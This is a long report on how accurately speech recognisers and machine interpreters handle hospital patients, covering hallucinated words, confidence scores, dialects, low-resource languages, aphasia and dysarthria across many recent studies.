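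These results are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the team reran the 187 segments that had produced hallucinations, and 12 still did. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the same segments. The team concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI, but this evidence was weak because they had selected the segments on which Whisper failed, and other systems could fail on different ones.

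### Newer models on noise, silence and missing words

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) later found the same fault in seven recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia, using real recordings of company earnings calls. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked any transcribed text that matched nothing in the audio. Depending on the recogniser, 21% to 44% of clips contained such text. Everyday rates would be far lower, because the team picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

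The invented text was mostly short and repetitive. On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent invented phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations, and the common ones included "thank you", "okay", "yeah" and "yes". If a nurse asks a patient whether she agrees to a procedure and the patient only sighs, an invented "yes" would look like consent.

Developers can train a recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking, but crude training also makes it drop real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian variant of Whisper whose training data included audio without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the empty-room clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for the model it was built from. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech, so it would be a poor interpreter for a patient who says "no, no, no". Zolkepli then trained models on both recordings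 without speech and recordings in which a voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best one wrote words for 2.4% of the empty-room clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, although it still wrote words for almost half of a larger set of recordings without voices.

The correct output for silence is nothing, but noise and half-heard speech are harder to handle. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked general-purpose audio models what the speaker said in clips without intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio was right 6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2%, although an open model, Llama-Omni2, was right almost every time. By contrast, on two silent clips in *MECAT* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro reported no speech, while one small open model produced "I'm gonna be a daddy". Two clips are weak evidence, but the wording of the task may explain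 some of the difference. Asking what the speaker says implies that someone is speaking, whereas *MECAT* asked for a caption. An instruction to interpret for a patient also implies that the patient has said something.

The test closest to the nurse's situation comes from *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which masked the key words in spoken questions so that no listener could have answered them. A model earned full marks for asking about the gap, half marks for a plain refusal and nothing for answering anyway. On conversational questions, Gemini 2.5 scored 63 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 25. On longer and acoustically harder recordings, Gemini 2.5 scored 11. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77% of the conversational questions correctly when the key words were audible, but scored 1 out of 100 when they were masked.

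Neither a cascade nor a single model prevents such guesses. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested one of each, both fairly small and old, on questions that the recording did not answer. Even when told they could say "I don't know", the cascade invented an answer to 67.7% of the questions and the single model to 69.8%.

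The cascade had done very well in an earlier version of the same experiment that used synthetic voices. The team therefore tested it on the same questions and passages with both synthetic and human voices. It invented answers to 11.1% of the unanswerable questions when a synthetic voice read the passage and to 65.9% when a human did, because synthetic speech is much easier to transcribe. A company that tests its interpreter only on synthetic patients could similarly overestimate how well it works.

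### Why the listener cannot tell

The translation looks the same whether the software gave the chosen sentence a probability of 73% or 99%. In both cases the nurse gets "I've been taking them since Sunday", with no "perhaps" unless somebody designs the software to add one.

Invented text also can't be reliably recognized by how strange it sounds. Barański and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations with a score for how unusual text looks to a language model. The score did little better than chance, reaching at most 62 on a scale where 50 is chance. A nurse who judges by whether a sentence sounds normal is unlikely to do better.

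The synthetic voice probably adds to the effect. A person who is unsure of something tends to slow down, trail off or sound as if she is asking. In a cascade, the speech synthesis program normally receives only the text, so it reads guesses and certainties in the same steady voice. Google says that its new live translator produces smooth speech that preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. This is an improvement in most conversations, but at a bedside it could deliver guessed words in a voice much like the patient's, and the nurse might take the steady tone as a sign that the patient is sure of her answer. If the copied voice does hesitate, it is copying the patient, who may know exactly when she took her pills but be short of breath.

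Before each session in Meet and on its phones, Google tells users that the translated speech is synthetic. That is a fair warning about the whole conversation, but it does not help a nurse identify the sentence she should check.

### Confidence scores

The software could report its doubt as a confidence score, its own estimate that a word or sentence is right. The simplest method averages the probabilities of the words that it chose. Another uses entropy, which measures how widely the model's predictions are spread over the candidates for each word:

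H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the candidates, and p is the probability of each. If one candidate has all the probability, H is 0. If two candidates have half each, H is 1 bit. H is about 0.85 bits for the slurred answer above, where the split was 73 to 27, and about 0.34 bits for the clear answer.

Software often averages entropy over a whole sentence, which can hide uncertainty about the word that matters. In an eight-word sentence, a model might predict seven words at 99 to 1, for an entropy of 0.08 each, while the eighth, the doubtful negative, has an entropy of 0.85. The average is about 0.18, the same as for a sentence in which every word is only slightly uncertain.

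A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that nine in ten words scored 90% are correct. Engineers can adjust the scores to match on a set of recordings, but the adjustment is only reliable for similar voices. The entropy also covers only the candidates to which the model gives some probability. Suppose a dialect word for "dizzy" sounds like the standard word for "tired", and the model has never learned the dialect word. Nearly all the probability goes to "tired", so the entropy is close to zero and the score is high. Even in the recordings of ordinary English that Min and colleagues used, 4.5% of the spoken words appeared in none of the top 20 transcripts. A score of 90% might therefore mean that nine in ten words are correct for a newsreader but only six in ten for the woman on the ward. A cut-off of 0.75, as in Fantinuoli's sample instruction, would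 accept the words in both cases.

Running the model several times and checking whether the answers agree does not solve this. Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten answers to each unanswerable question and used entropy to measure how much their meanings varied. This measure scored 51, on a scale where 50 is chance, at predicting which questions the model would wrongly answer. For 92% of the questions, all ten samples led to the same verdict, usually because the model repeated the same invented answer. Koenecke and colleagues looked for hallucinations by comparing two runs, and warned that they had probably missed any that were the same in both.

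Reading the model's internal activity works better. On the same questions, a small classifier that read this activity before the model produced a word scored 77, although that figure rests on only 25 questions that the model correctly declined to answer.

In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, a paper from Apple, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with noisy recordings. When asked whether they could transcribe a recording reliably, audio models mostly answered yes, even for recordings they transcribed badly. The team also sorted recordings into four classes by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words spoken. Average word probability and average entropy predicted the class with scores of about 66 and 67 out of 100. A small add-on that read the part of the model that processes sound scored 81, and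 78 on unfamiliar voices and noises. It enlarged that part of the model by only about 0.05%, so the added size is not the obstacle.

The add-on would let an interpreter ask for a repetition before it interprets anything. But Javadi and colleagues trained and tested it on clearly read English with added noise, and they excluded recordings that the model transcribed badly even without noise. The excluded recordings resemble the speech of the patients who matter most here, which is hard to recognise even in a quiet room. The four classes also count all words equally, so a missing "not" in a ten-word sentence gives a WER of 10%, which the scheme labels "minor degradation".

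## How accurate are machine interpreters with patients, dialects and low-resource languages?

In tests published in 2026, machine interpreters ranged from performing nearly as well as certified interpreters to making a clinically significant error in a third of the passages they translated. Language explains part of that range, and much of the rest depends on whose words the machines were given and in what form. Almost no test used a patient's own voice.

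### Doctors' speech in six languages

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the app with trained interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept every "ah" and change of direction. In early 2026 an investigator read each passage into Google Translate's voice mode, once for each of six languages, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English translated all the results back into English (back-translation), and two researchers compared these versions with what the doctors had said. A clinician who did not know which versions came from the app judged whether each error could affect care.

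The app made a clinically significant error in 28 of 84 passages (33.3%), and the interpreters did so in four (4.8%). In one error, the app translated a doctor's "every morning even if you don't have a headache" as "If you don't have a headache every morning". In another, the doctor explained autoimmune disease as the body attacking itself, which the app translated as "self-prevention".

| Language | App: passages with a clinically significant error (of 14) | Interpreter (of 14) |
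|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

The app's rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese together and 42.9% for the four less common languages. The human interpreters had completed four-week courses, and none held national certification. Three of their four significant errors came from the Amharic interpreter, so a poor performance by one interpreter or back-translator could change the human rate a lot.

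The paper reports two different chi-squared statistics for clinical errors, 45.07 in the abstract and 24.00 in the results section. Only the second fits the counts in the paper's table, but either would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The table also lists eight Burmese passages as clinically wrong and only four as linguistically wrong, although the clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as wrong. Perhaps the linguistic column counts only the worst category. More importantly, the same 14 passages were used for all six languages. A passage that is hard to translate into Swahili is probably hard to translate into Burmese too, so the 84 results are weaker evidence than 84 independent tests would be.

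The app presumably had the easier task, because it heard an investigator reading aloud while the interpreters heard a doctor thinking aloud. But nobody spoke to the app in Amharic or Burmese, so the study doesn't show how well it would have understood a patient. The study also predates Google's newer live translator.

### Two favourable results

Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, tested an English–Spanish app built by their own university, UTHealth Houston. Native speakers acted out three scripted visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated recordings of the app and certified interpreters from 1 to 5, without being told which was which.

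The study used a non-inferiority design, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new method may be and still count as good enough, then check whether the data rule out a larger gap. Here the margin was 0.30 points. LingualAI met the test on meaning, where it averaged 4.70 against the interpreters' 4.82, and on medical terminology and completeness. It did not meet the test on clarity, grammar, cultural appropriateness or any measure of voice, and it trailed the interpreters by 1.13 points on fluency. Its translations were better than its voice, which is arguably safer than the reverse, because a stilted voice reminds the nurse that she is listening to a machine.

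An average rating is a poor measure of danger, though. If the app had dropped a "not" from one of the scripts' 33 lines and every rater had given that line 1 instead of 5, the average would have fallen by only about 0.12. The clinicians also agreed only modestly (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and only four of the nine rated the third script.

The other favourable result comes from real patients. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 heart and lung consultations at a Taiwanese hospital for *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 translated utterances from 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate.

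However, the team gave GPT-4o typed verbatim transcripts instead of the patients' speech, so it started from the right words every time. The team also excluded patients whose doctor thought a medical or cognitive condition kept them from communicating effectively. The raters did not see utterances that all three systems had translated identically, which would tend to widen the measured gap between the systems.

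One of the paper's examples of a good translation has a subtler problem. A relative stumbled over a word and then said that the patient's kidney values were very bad and that he really could not have any more injections. Google Translate turned the kidney values into a "kidney index finger". GPT-4o translated the kidney values correctly, but its Japanese adds that somebody had told the family about the injections. This addition turns the relative's opinion into a report of medical advice, and a new doctor might look for an instruction that nobody gave.

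The interpreters who rated GPT-4o liked that it clarified implicit meaning and restructured fragmented sentences. That is reasonable in a conversation between articulate people, but a system would do the same to the fragmented speech of a confused patient, and the study did not include such patients.

### What an error rate means over a whole visit

Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Beyond translation*, that most of the evidence on machine translation in care concerns written text. They describe a test of discharge instructions in which GPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, GPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%.

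These results sound much better than Feinberg and colleagues' 33.3%, but they are measured per sentence, while the 33.3% is measured per passage. Suppose a 78-word passage has five sentences and a system gets 92% of sentences right, with errors falling at random. The chance that all five are right is 0.92 to the fifth power, or about 66%, so about a third of passages would contain an error. The two figures may therefore reflect similar quality.

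The consultations that Chao and colleagues recorded averaged 122.5 utterances, so an interpreter that got 98% of them right would still make two or three mistakes per visit. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the mistakes affect small talk or information about a medicine such as a blood thinner, and on whether anyone notices them.

Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, counted the mistakes people noticed when Google Translate interpreted simulated consultations in five languages. A professional interpreter played the parent of a feverish child, and a bilingual clinician played the doctor. Each speaker could read the app's transcript of their own words and repeat a sentence up to twice if the transcript was wrong. They ran the tests in early 2023, so the accuracy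 figures are old.

In Spanish, the app got 76.1% of 109 paragraphs right at the first attempt and 93.6% after repeats. The improvement came from speakers who could read the screen and correct the app.

The transcript helps only if the mistake happens in the speech recognition. In Urdu, nobody caught 11 of the 109 paragraphs that the app got wrong, and in Mandarin nobody caught 12. One Urdu speaker said that the child would normally have had two or three more diapers. The app transcribed this correctly but translated it into English as "between one and 2000 diapers". A doctor would notice that, but would be less likely to notice "four" in place of "ten", which was a risk when the speaker used a Taiwanese variety of Mandarin.

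The app also did worse translating from the other languages into English than out of English. Patients' speech usually has to be translated into English, and Feinberg and colleagues did not test that direction.

### How often do human interpreters err?

Trained interpreters leave things out. *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (a 2025 pilot study) gives examples from English–Chinese conversations. When a doctor said that something was important for managing stomach acidity, the interpreter said only that it was very important. Another interpreter, who could see the figures from a kidney test on a screen through speech recognition, read out all three but left out that the results had improved.

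Untrained interpreters do worse than professionals. In the classic 2012 study, Glenn Flores and colleagues compared professional interpreters, untrained interpreters and visits with no interpreter. Feinberg and colleagues, summarising later research, also conclude that errors with clinical consequences are more frequent when relatives or untrained staff interpret. A relative, unlike a machine, may also have personal reasons to change an answer.

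For many patients, the realistic alternative to an app is a relative or nobody. Brandenberger and colleagues cite a children's emergency department that used professional interpreters for only 15% of the patients who needed them, although phone interpreting was available around the clock. Chao and colleagues cite a review of 29 studies in which any form of interpreting was better than none. By that reasoning, an app that gets two thirds of passages right is better than nothing on a night ward. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) objects that hospitals that accept this reasoning will come to treat a lower standard as normal for patients who speak another language.

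Both can be right, since one is about tonight and the other about next year's budget. But the evidence does not settle even the question about tonight, because none of the machine tests described here compared the app with a grandson. An app could also be worse than nothing if a fluent but wrong translation kept a nurse from calling for help when she would have called had she known she did not understand.

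Interpreting errors can also end up in the patient's medical record. Many clinics now use AI note-takers, which listen to a visit and draft the record. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five English–Spanish visits in which the interpreter made 20 scripted errors. Two commercial note-takers copied 11 and 12 of these errors into the record, including eight and ten of the ten made in interpreting the patient.

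In one script, the patient said that she did not hear well, but the interpreter left this out. One note-taker then recorded that she had "no other hearing problems", turning the omission into a denial. With a machine interpreter, a note-taking program could copy the interpreter's guess into the record, and a doctor reading the note later would see no sign that the conversation had been interpreted.

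In the same study, one note-taking program sometimes used the original Spanish instead of the interpretation. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, the note still included it because the program had picked it up from the parent's own words. Software that processes both the original speech and the interpretation could therefore serve as a check on human or machine interpreters, in languages it handles well.

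### Dialects: pulled towards the standard

In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognisers on children's stories aired by Bavaria's public broadcaster and read by 19 professional speakers in Franconian, Bavarian and Swabian dialects. The best recogniser, Whisper large-v3, had a word error rate of 31% when it turned the dialects into Standard German, compared with 9% for speakers of Standard German.

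The 31% overstates the problem, because it also counts acceptable alternatives as errors. Native speakers gave the output 3.9 out of 5 for how well it kept the meaning. Whisper got 10% of words wrong if they were the same in the dialect and the standard language, 20% if they differed in pronunciation or ending, and 63% if the dialect used a different word altogether.

Such words are common in everyday talk. In the dialect of Saarbrücken, a potato is a "Grumbier" and a pavement is a "Troddwaa", from the French "trottoir" (*Saar-Voice*, 2026). A recogniser that wasn't trained on "Troddwaa" can't match it to the standard word "Gehsteig" by adjusting for accent.

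The type of recogniser matters too. Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German version than to what the speaker had pronounced. Models that do not generate their text with a language model stayed closer to the sounds of the dialect but made more errors overall. Here again, the prior favours familiar words. This is useful when the model recognises the dialect word, because the nurse wants the standard one. When the model does not recognise it, the nurse gets a familiar word that the patient never used. In one story, the transcript of an order to spread out and search for a coin had "swarmers" and "reading" in place of the two verbs.

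More dialect data does not always improve accuracy. A version of Whisper trained further on Swiss German did worse than the original on nearly all the Bavarian recordings. It did slightly better only on Swabian, the closest relative of Swiss German in the set, and only when the researchers compared its output with the dialect wording.

Some dialect words are harder still because they look like standard ones. In Spain, "constipado" means having a cold, while in much of Latin America it means constipated. The recogniser can transcribe the word correctly and with high confidence, and the translation can still give the doctor the wrong symptom. The patient would not catch this error by reading the transcript, because the transcript is correct.

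### Arabic and Chinese

Results for Arabic and Chinese dialects are more recent and often worse. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial and open speech recognisers on conversations collected from YouTube. For Egypt, the best system had a word error rate of 7.8% on an established test of read sentences and 37.1% on the YouTube conversations. The best results for other Arabic-speaking regions ranged from 13.8% in Syria to 51.3% in Morocco.

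For Chinese dialects, the researchers counted wrong characters instead of words. The lowest error rate for any system was 6% in Cantonese and 43% in Gan, which people speak mainly in Jiangxi province. A clinic may get worse results because it has to use whichever system it has bought. Gemini 3.0 Flash had an error rate of 73% on Gan and 116% on Xiang, from neighbouring Hunan. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts characters that the system added.

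Machine interpreters are less accurate over a bad phone line. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition for Arabic dialect systems. On recordings that imitated a very poor connection, the winning team had a word error rate of 43%, compared with 81% for an unmodified Whisper. This matters for patients who reach an interpreter by phone from home.

The competition also tested translation from dialect speech directly into English. On the BLEU scale, a translation becomes understandable at a score of roughly 30 and is almost useless below 10. The system the organisers describe scored 27 for Jordanian, 20 for Palestinian and Egyptian, 8.5 for Moroccan and 0.4 for Emirati speech. The Emirati score is so low that something other than the dialect may have caused it.

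All these scores are somewhat too harsh. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so a recogniser is marked wrong for spellings a native speaker would accept. Sullivan and colleagues found that ignoring variants of a single letter removed about 2% of the measured errors, and they treat that as a minimum. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026), which tested 16 language models on 16 dialects, raises the same objection to scoring a translation against a single correct version, but still calls the task challenging. Spelling cannot explain why the same kind of system does three or four times worse in Morocco than in Syria.

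Translation back to the patient is also difficult. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026) reports that a translation into dialect can keep the meaning but use the wrong gender, the wrong level of politeness or the forms of formal Arabic. An educated listener would merely find this odd, but an old woman who never went to school may not follow formal Arabic well, and may nod even when she doesn't understand.

### The wrong language, and the detour through English

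Before a system can recognise speech well, it or its user has to identify the language. In the NADI competition, a program that identified Arabic dialects was right 81% of the time on the kind of recordings it had learned from, but only 29% of the time on new recordings from six countries, where the best competitor reached 56%. If an interpreter chooses a speech model based on the patient's dialect, a wrong guess affects everything that follows. Perhaps for that reason, the teams that had to transcribe mixed dialects all used general models instead of dialect identification.

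Interpreting apps can also make this kind of mistake in their output. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested GPT-5.4 and a small Gemini model on translating English into Kurmanji, the Kurdish of most Kurds in Turkey. Both produced Sorani, the Kurdish of much of Iraq and Iran, which uses a different alphabet. A nurse who sees Kurdish on her screen has no reason to doubt it. Only the patient could tell her that it is the wrong Kurdish, but the patient can communicate with her only through the app.

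For many language pairs, developers have too little data to train a direct translation system, so the system translates through English. Information can be lost even if both translations are correct. German "Lehrerin" (a female teacher) becomes "teacher" in English, so a system translating into Spanish has to guess between "profesor" and "profesora". Human interpreters have the same problem when they relay through a third language in court.

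Errors in one translation step can also cause errors in the next. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tried to improve language models' answers to questions in Arabic dialects by translating the questions into English and then into formal Arabic. The paper suggests that mistakes in the first translation caused more in the second, and the pattern held across all the dialects it covered.

### Refugee and Indigenous languages

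In their main test, Bansal and colleagues used products from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the Gemini model, to translate 2,100 written sentences about the pandemic and related subjects in 36 languages. They called a system usable if it passed minimum scores on two measures of overlap with a human translation, and they checked these thresholds against a small human evaluation. No system was usable in either direction for Dinka, from South Sudan, or for Eritrean Tigrinya, Kinyarwanda, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. Of the African languages, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic had usable translation in both directions, which a conversation requires.

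In this written test, the systems translated better into English than out of it, the reverse of what Brandenberger and colleagues found with speech. The likely reason is that written tests skip speech recognition. A system trained on a great deal of English text can write good English from a correct Tigrinya sentence, but at a bedside it first has to transcribe the patient's speech correctly. Anyone relying on the written results would wrongly expect the patient's side of the conversation to be easier to interpret.

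Quality also changes without notice. On one of the two measures, Google's score for Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. A hospital that approved the product based on its 2023 score would have been using a much worse version in 2025.

The gap between fluency and accuracy is clearest in languages with even less material. *ELR-1000* (2025) collected texts from speakers of endangered Indigenous languages in India and had people rate machine translations of them into English. Nearly all the models scored higher for fluency than for accuracy, which the paper calls "fluent falsehood". When a cook said that she was going to make a curry of star fruit and fish, Gemini changed the star fruit to bamboo shoot. When she listed her tools, the translation replaced the mortar and pestle with a cutting board and a gas stove.

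When the researchers gave Gemini more context, it restored the star fruit and the mortar and pestle to the list, but still included a chopping board, a plausible kitchen item that she had not mentioned. The model could make similarly plausible errors when a patient lists the plants she takes for her blood pressure, and some plants interact badly with blood thinners.

The human translations used to score machine translation can be wrong. For *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), annotators rechecked the translations in a widely used test set. In the sample for Jinghpaw, a language spoken mainly in northern Myanmar, they found one fully correct sentence and 13 with critical errors. A system that translated Jinghpaw perfectly would score poorly on such a test, so a good score would be weak evidence of accuracy.

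### Speakers missing from the tests

One of these studies, by Tu and colleagues, tested speech recognition systems on ten hours of older adults' speech in English and ten in Chinese. The best systems got 13.5% of the English words and 9.1% of the Chinese characters wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe got more than a third wrong in both languages. The team had no matching recordings of younger adults, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from age.

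The speakers were also people whose conversations had ended up on YouTube. The team removed recordings that its annotators could not make out, which is sensible for a test that needs a correct answer for every sentence, but it left out speech that a careful human listener finds unclear. Such speech was also missing from the Bavarian recordings, which used professional readers, and from the Taiwanese recordings, which used patients whose doctors thought they could communicate well.

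Frail patients are also missing from the studies, because people who are exhausted, frightened or unable to give consent are hard to recruit. Studies of recorded visits leave out patients whose relatives spoke for them. Separate studies of impaired speech find much higher error rates, but they deal mostly with English. Almost no tests of live speech include speakers of Dinka or Jinghpaw of any age.

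The woman with the blood thinner is old, speaks a dialect and slurs her words. Researchers have tested speakers with each of these traits separately, but none of the studies here measured the traits in combination. Together they probably cause more errors than the sum of their separate effects, because people and machines both use the clear words in a sentence to work out the unclear ones, and her sentences contain few clear words.

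## What happens when the speaker has aphasia, dysarthria or another speech impairment?

A stroke can cause dysarthria, aphasia or both. A speaker with dysarthria has trouble pronouncing words but still chooses the right ones, while a speaker with aphasia may pronounce everything clearly but be unable to find the word she wants, say a wrong one or abandon the sentence halfway.

A listener can learn to understand one person's slurred speech. Paulo Condado, a researcher in Portugal with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, took a database course that Fernando Lobo taught more than 25 years ago. Lobo could not understand his questions, so a classmate repeated them. Lobo now understands him almost perfectly and repeats his words for strangers. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, compare this to interpreting from a foreign language. Familiarity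 probably helps less with aphasia, because the speaker may not say the key word at all, and even her husband would then have to guess it.

### Slurred speech and standard recognisers

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) reports September 2025 tests of eight commercial services on recordings from TORGO, an English research collection. The eight speakers had cerebral palsy or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. None of the services had been trained on the speakers' voices.

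| Dysarthria | Speakers | Lowest WER of the eight services | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Most speech recognition services handled mild dysarthria about as well as unimpaired speech. With severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong. These figures are imprecise because they come from only eight people, and the average word error rate within the severe group ranged from 49% for one speaker to 77% for another. One recogniser's medical version, tuned for medical vocabulary, did no better than its ordinary version, so a hospital should not expect a "medical" product to be better at recognising slurred speech.

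The test left out phrases of one or two words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop". A tired patient may say little else, and the software has no neighbouring words to help it recognise such short answers. Two services returned nothing for 14 of the severe recordings. The scoring treats a blank as 100% wrong, the same as a sentence with every word wrong, but a blank is much safer because the nurse can see that something is missing.

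GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages when the speech was severely impaired, and telling it to transcribe the English word for word cut its word error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%. Also telling it to write unclear words as they sounded instead of guessing made little difference. None of the instructions consistently helped the Gemini models, which sometimes did worse with them.

A nurse might also try telling the software what is wrong with the patient. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested this on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, a much larger American collection. They compared 25 recent systems, and the best had a WER of 13.4%. They then gave ten of the models the speaker's diagnosis, and in some runs a clinician's ratings of the voice as well. This made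 almost no difference to some models and made others worse. In two models they checked further, a different speaker's clinical details worked about as well as the right ones, so any effect apparently came from the presence of extra text rather than from its meaning.

Further training on impaired speech cut one model's word error rate (WER) from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers whose voices were not in its training data. This is the most encouraging result for patients the software has never heard before. But the 6.7% is an average that includes many people with milder impairments, and errors rose steeply with severity. The recordings also included nobody whose dysarthria came from a stroke.

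### Recognisers trained on one voice

Condado also trained a recogniser on his own speech. In August and September 2026 he read 765 of his own sentences into a webcam microphone, about three hours and twenty minutes of speech. He and Lobo used the recordings to adapt Whisper by adding a small set of adjustable numbers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, which a good desktop computer can handle. Lobo then wrote 100 new sentences without having seen the first set, and Condado recorded them on a different day. The large Whisper model's word error rate on the new sentences fell from 30.4% to 12.4%.

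Condado built a phone app around this recogniser. He presses a button, speaks and presses it again, and a synthetic voice repeats the sentence about two seconds later. Before that, he could only type what he wanted to say and have a computer read it out, and few people were willing to wait while he typed. He now uses the app to order coffee and explain research ideas. This is one man's experience with software he wrote himself, and the 12.4% comes from sentences read aloud. However, he did test the app in the situations he built it for.

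Some of the remaining errors disappear when the phone reads the text aloud. If the recogniser writes "I want I scream" for "I want ice cream", the listener still hears the right sentence. An interpreter that translates the written text would lose that advantage, because "I scream" and "ice cream" sound nothing alike in most other languages. The same recogniser would therefore make more harmful errors in a translation app than in Condado's.

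Condado also hears and understands the output, so he can repeat a sentence when the phone gets it wrong. The woman with the blood thinner could do a similar check if the software repeated her words clearly in her own dialect before translating them, but she would need good hearing and enough energy to object.

Recording 765 sentences is hard for someone who tires easily, and a patient who had a stroke last night has no recordings of her new voice. *The Universal Personalizer* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tried to adapt speech recognition to a speaker with only a handful of examples. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on many impaired speakers so that it could use sample recordings supplied with each request. Its word error rate was 16.3% with no samples from the speaker, 11.3% with five recordings and their transcripts, and 9.5% with 19.

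Using five recordings from a different speaker raised the word error rate to 18.8%, which is higher than with no recordings. On a shared ward tablet, the last patient's recordings would therefore make transcription less accurate for the next patient unless the software cleared them. The method also needs correct transcripts of the five recordings. To provide these, the patient could read prepared sentences aloud or, if she cannot read, repeat them after someone who speaks her dialect.

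A model trained separately for each user still did better on a subset of the recordings, with a word error rate of 11.3% against 13.9% for the shared model. For speakers with severe dysarthria, 26.7% of words were wrong even with 19 samples.

Reported gains can also be larger than patients would see in practice. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026, short title) reports that errors fell more when the test sentence had appeared in the training data than when the speaker had. A recogniser trained on "turn on the kitchen light" a thousand times can recognise it from a few sounds. Patients mostly say sentences that were not in the training data, so Lobo's newly written test sentences make the result for Condado more believable.

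### Aphasia and the length of a pause

The largest comparison for aphasia is *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which tested six commercial recognisers (Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI's Whisper and Rev AI) on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. Their average word error rate was 7% for people without aphasia. It was 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who produce whole sentences with wrong words or sounds in them, and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to get words out and speak in short phrases.

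| Type of aphasia | Speakers | Speaks fluently | Understands speech well | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic (trouble finding words) | 98 | yes | yes | 12% |
| Conduction (trouble repeating words) | 32 | yes | yes | 16% |
| Wernicke's | 19 | yes | no | 18% |
| Broca's | 89 | no | yes | 22% |
| Global | 12 | no | no | 31% |

An interpreter needs to respond differently to different impairments. A man with Broca's aphasia will often understand a short question and can answer it with a word or a gesture. A woman with Wernicke's aphasia may speak fluently but not understand the question, so her "yes" is weak evidence of what she means. An interpreter could also easily turn her fluent speech into a smooth but misleading translation.

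Error rates in everyday use are probably higher than these, because the team dropped every recording that contained an unintelligible word, in case that word kept the software from understanding the rest. On the other hand, the transcripts date from October 2023, and the companies have since released newer models. There are few newer figures for aphasia. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia* (Kollapally and Akes) compared four freely available models after further training on aphasic speech. The best, again a version of Whisper, had a median WER of about 21%, but the test material lasted only 21 minutes. All four models lost verbs more often than nouns. A transcript could therefore keep "pills" and "Sunday" but lose "stopped", and look usable while omitting what the nurse asked about.

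Speech recognisers can mistake a long pause for the end of speech. When Mei and colleagues first ran Microsoft's recogniser on its default setting, it ignored everything after a long silence, and the WER was 79%. They had to switch to a continuous mode to get a fair result. A consecutive interpreter also has to decide after every silence whether the speaker has finished. If a man says "I took them", searches for a word for six seconds and then says "last month", an app that doesn't wait long enough will already have told the nurse that he took them.

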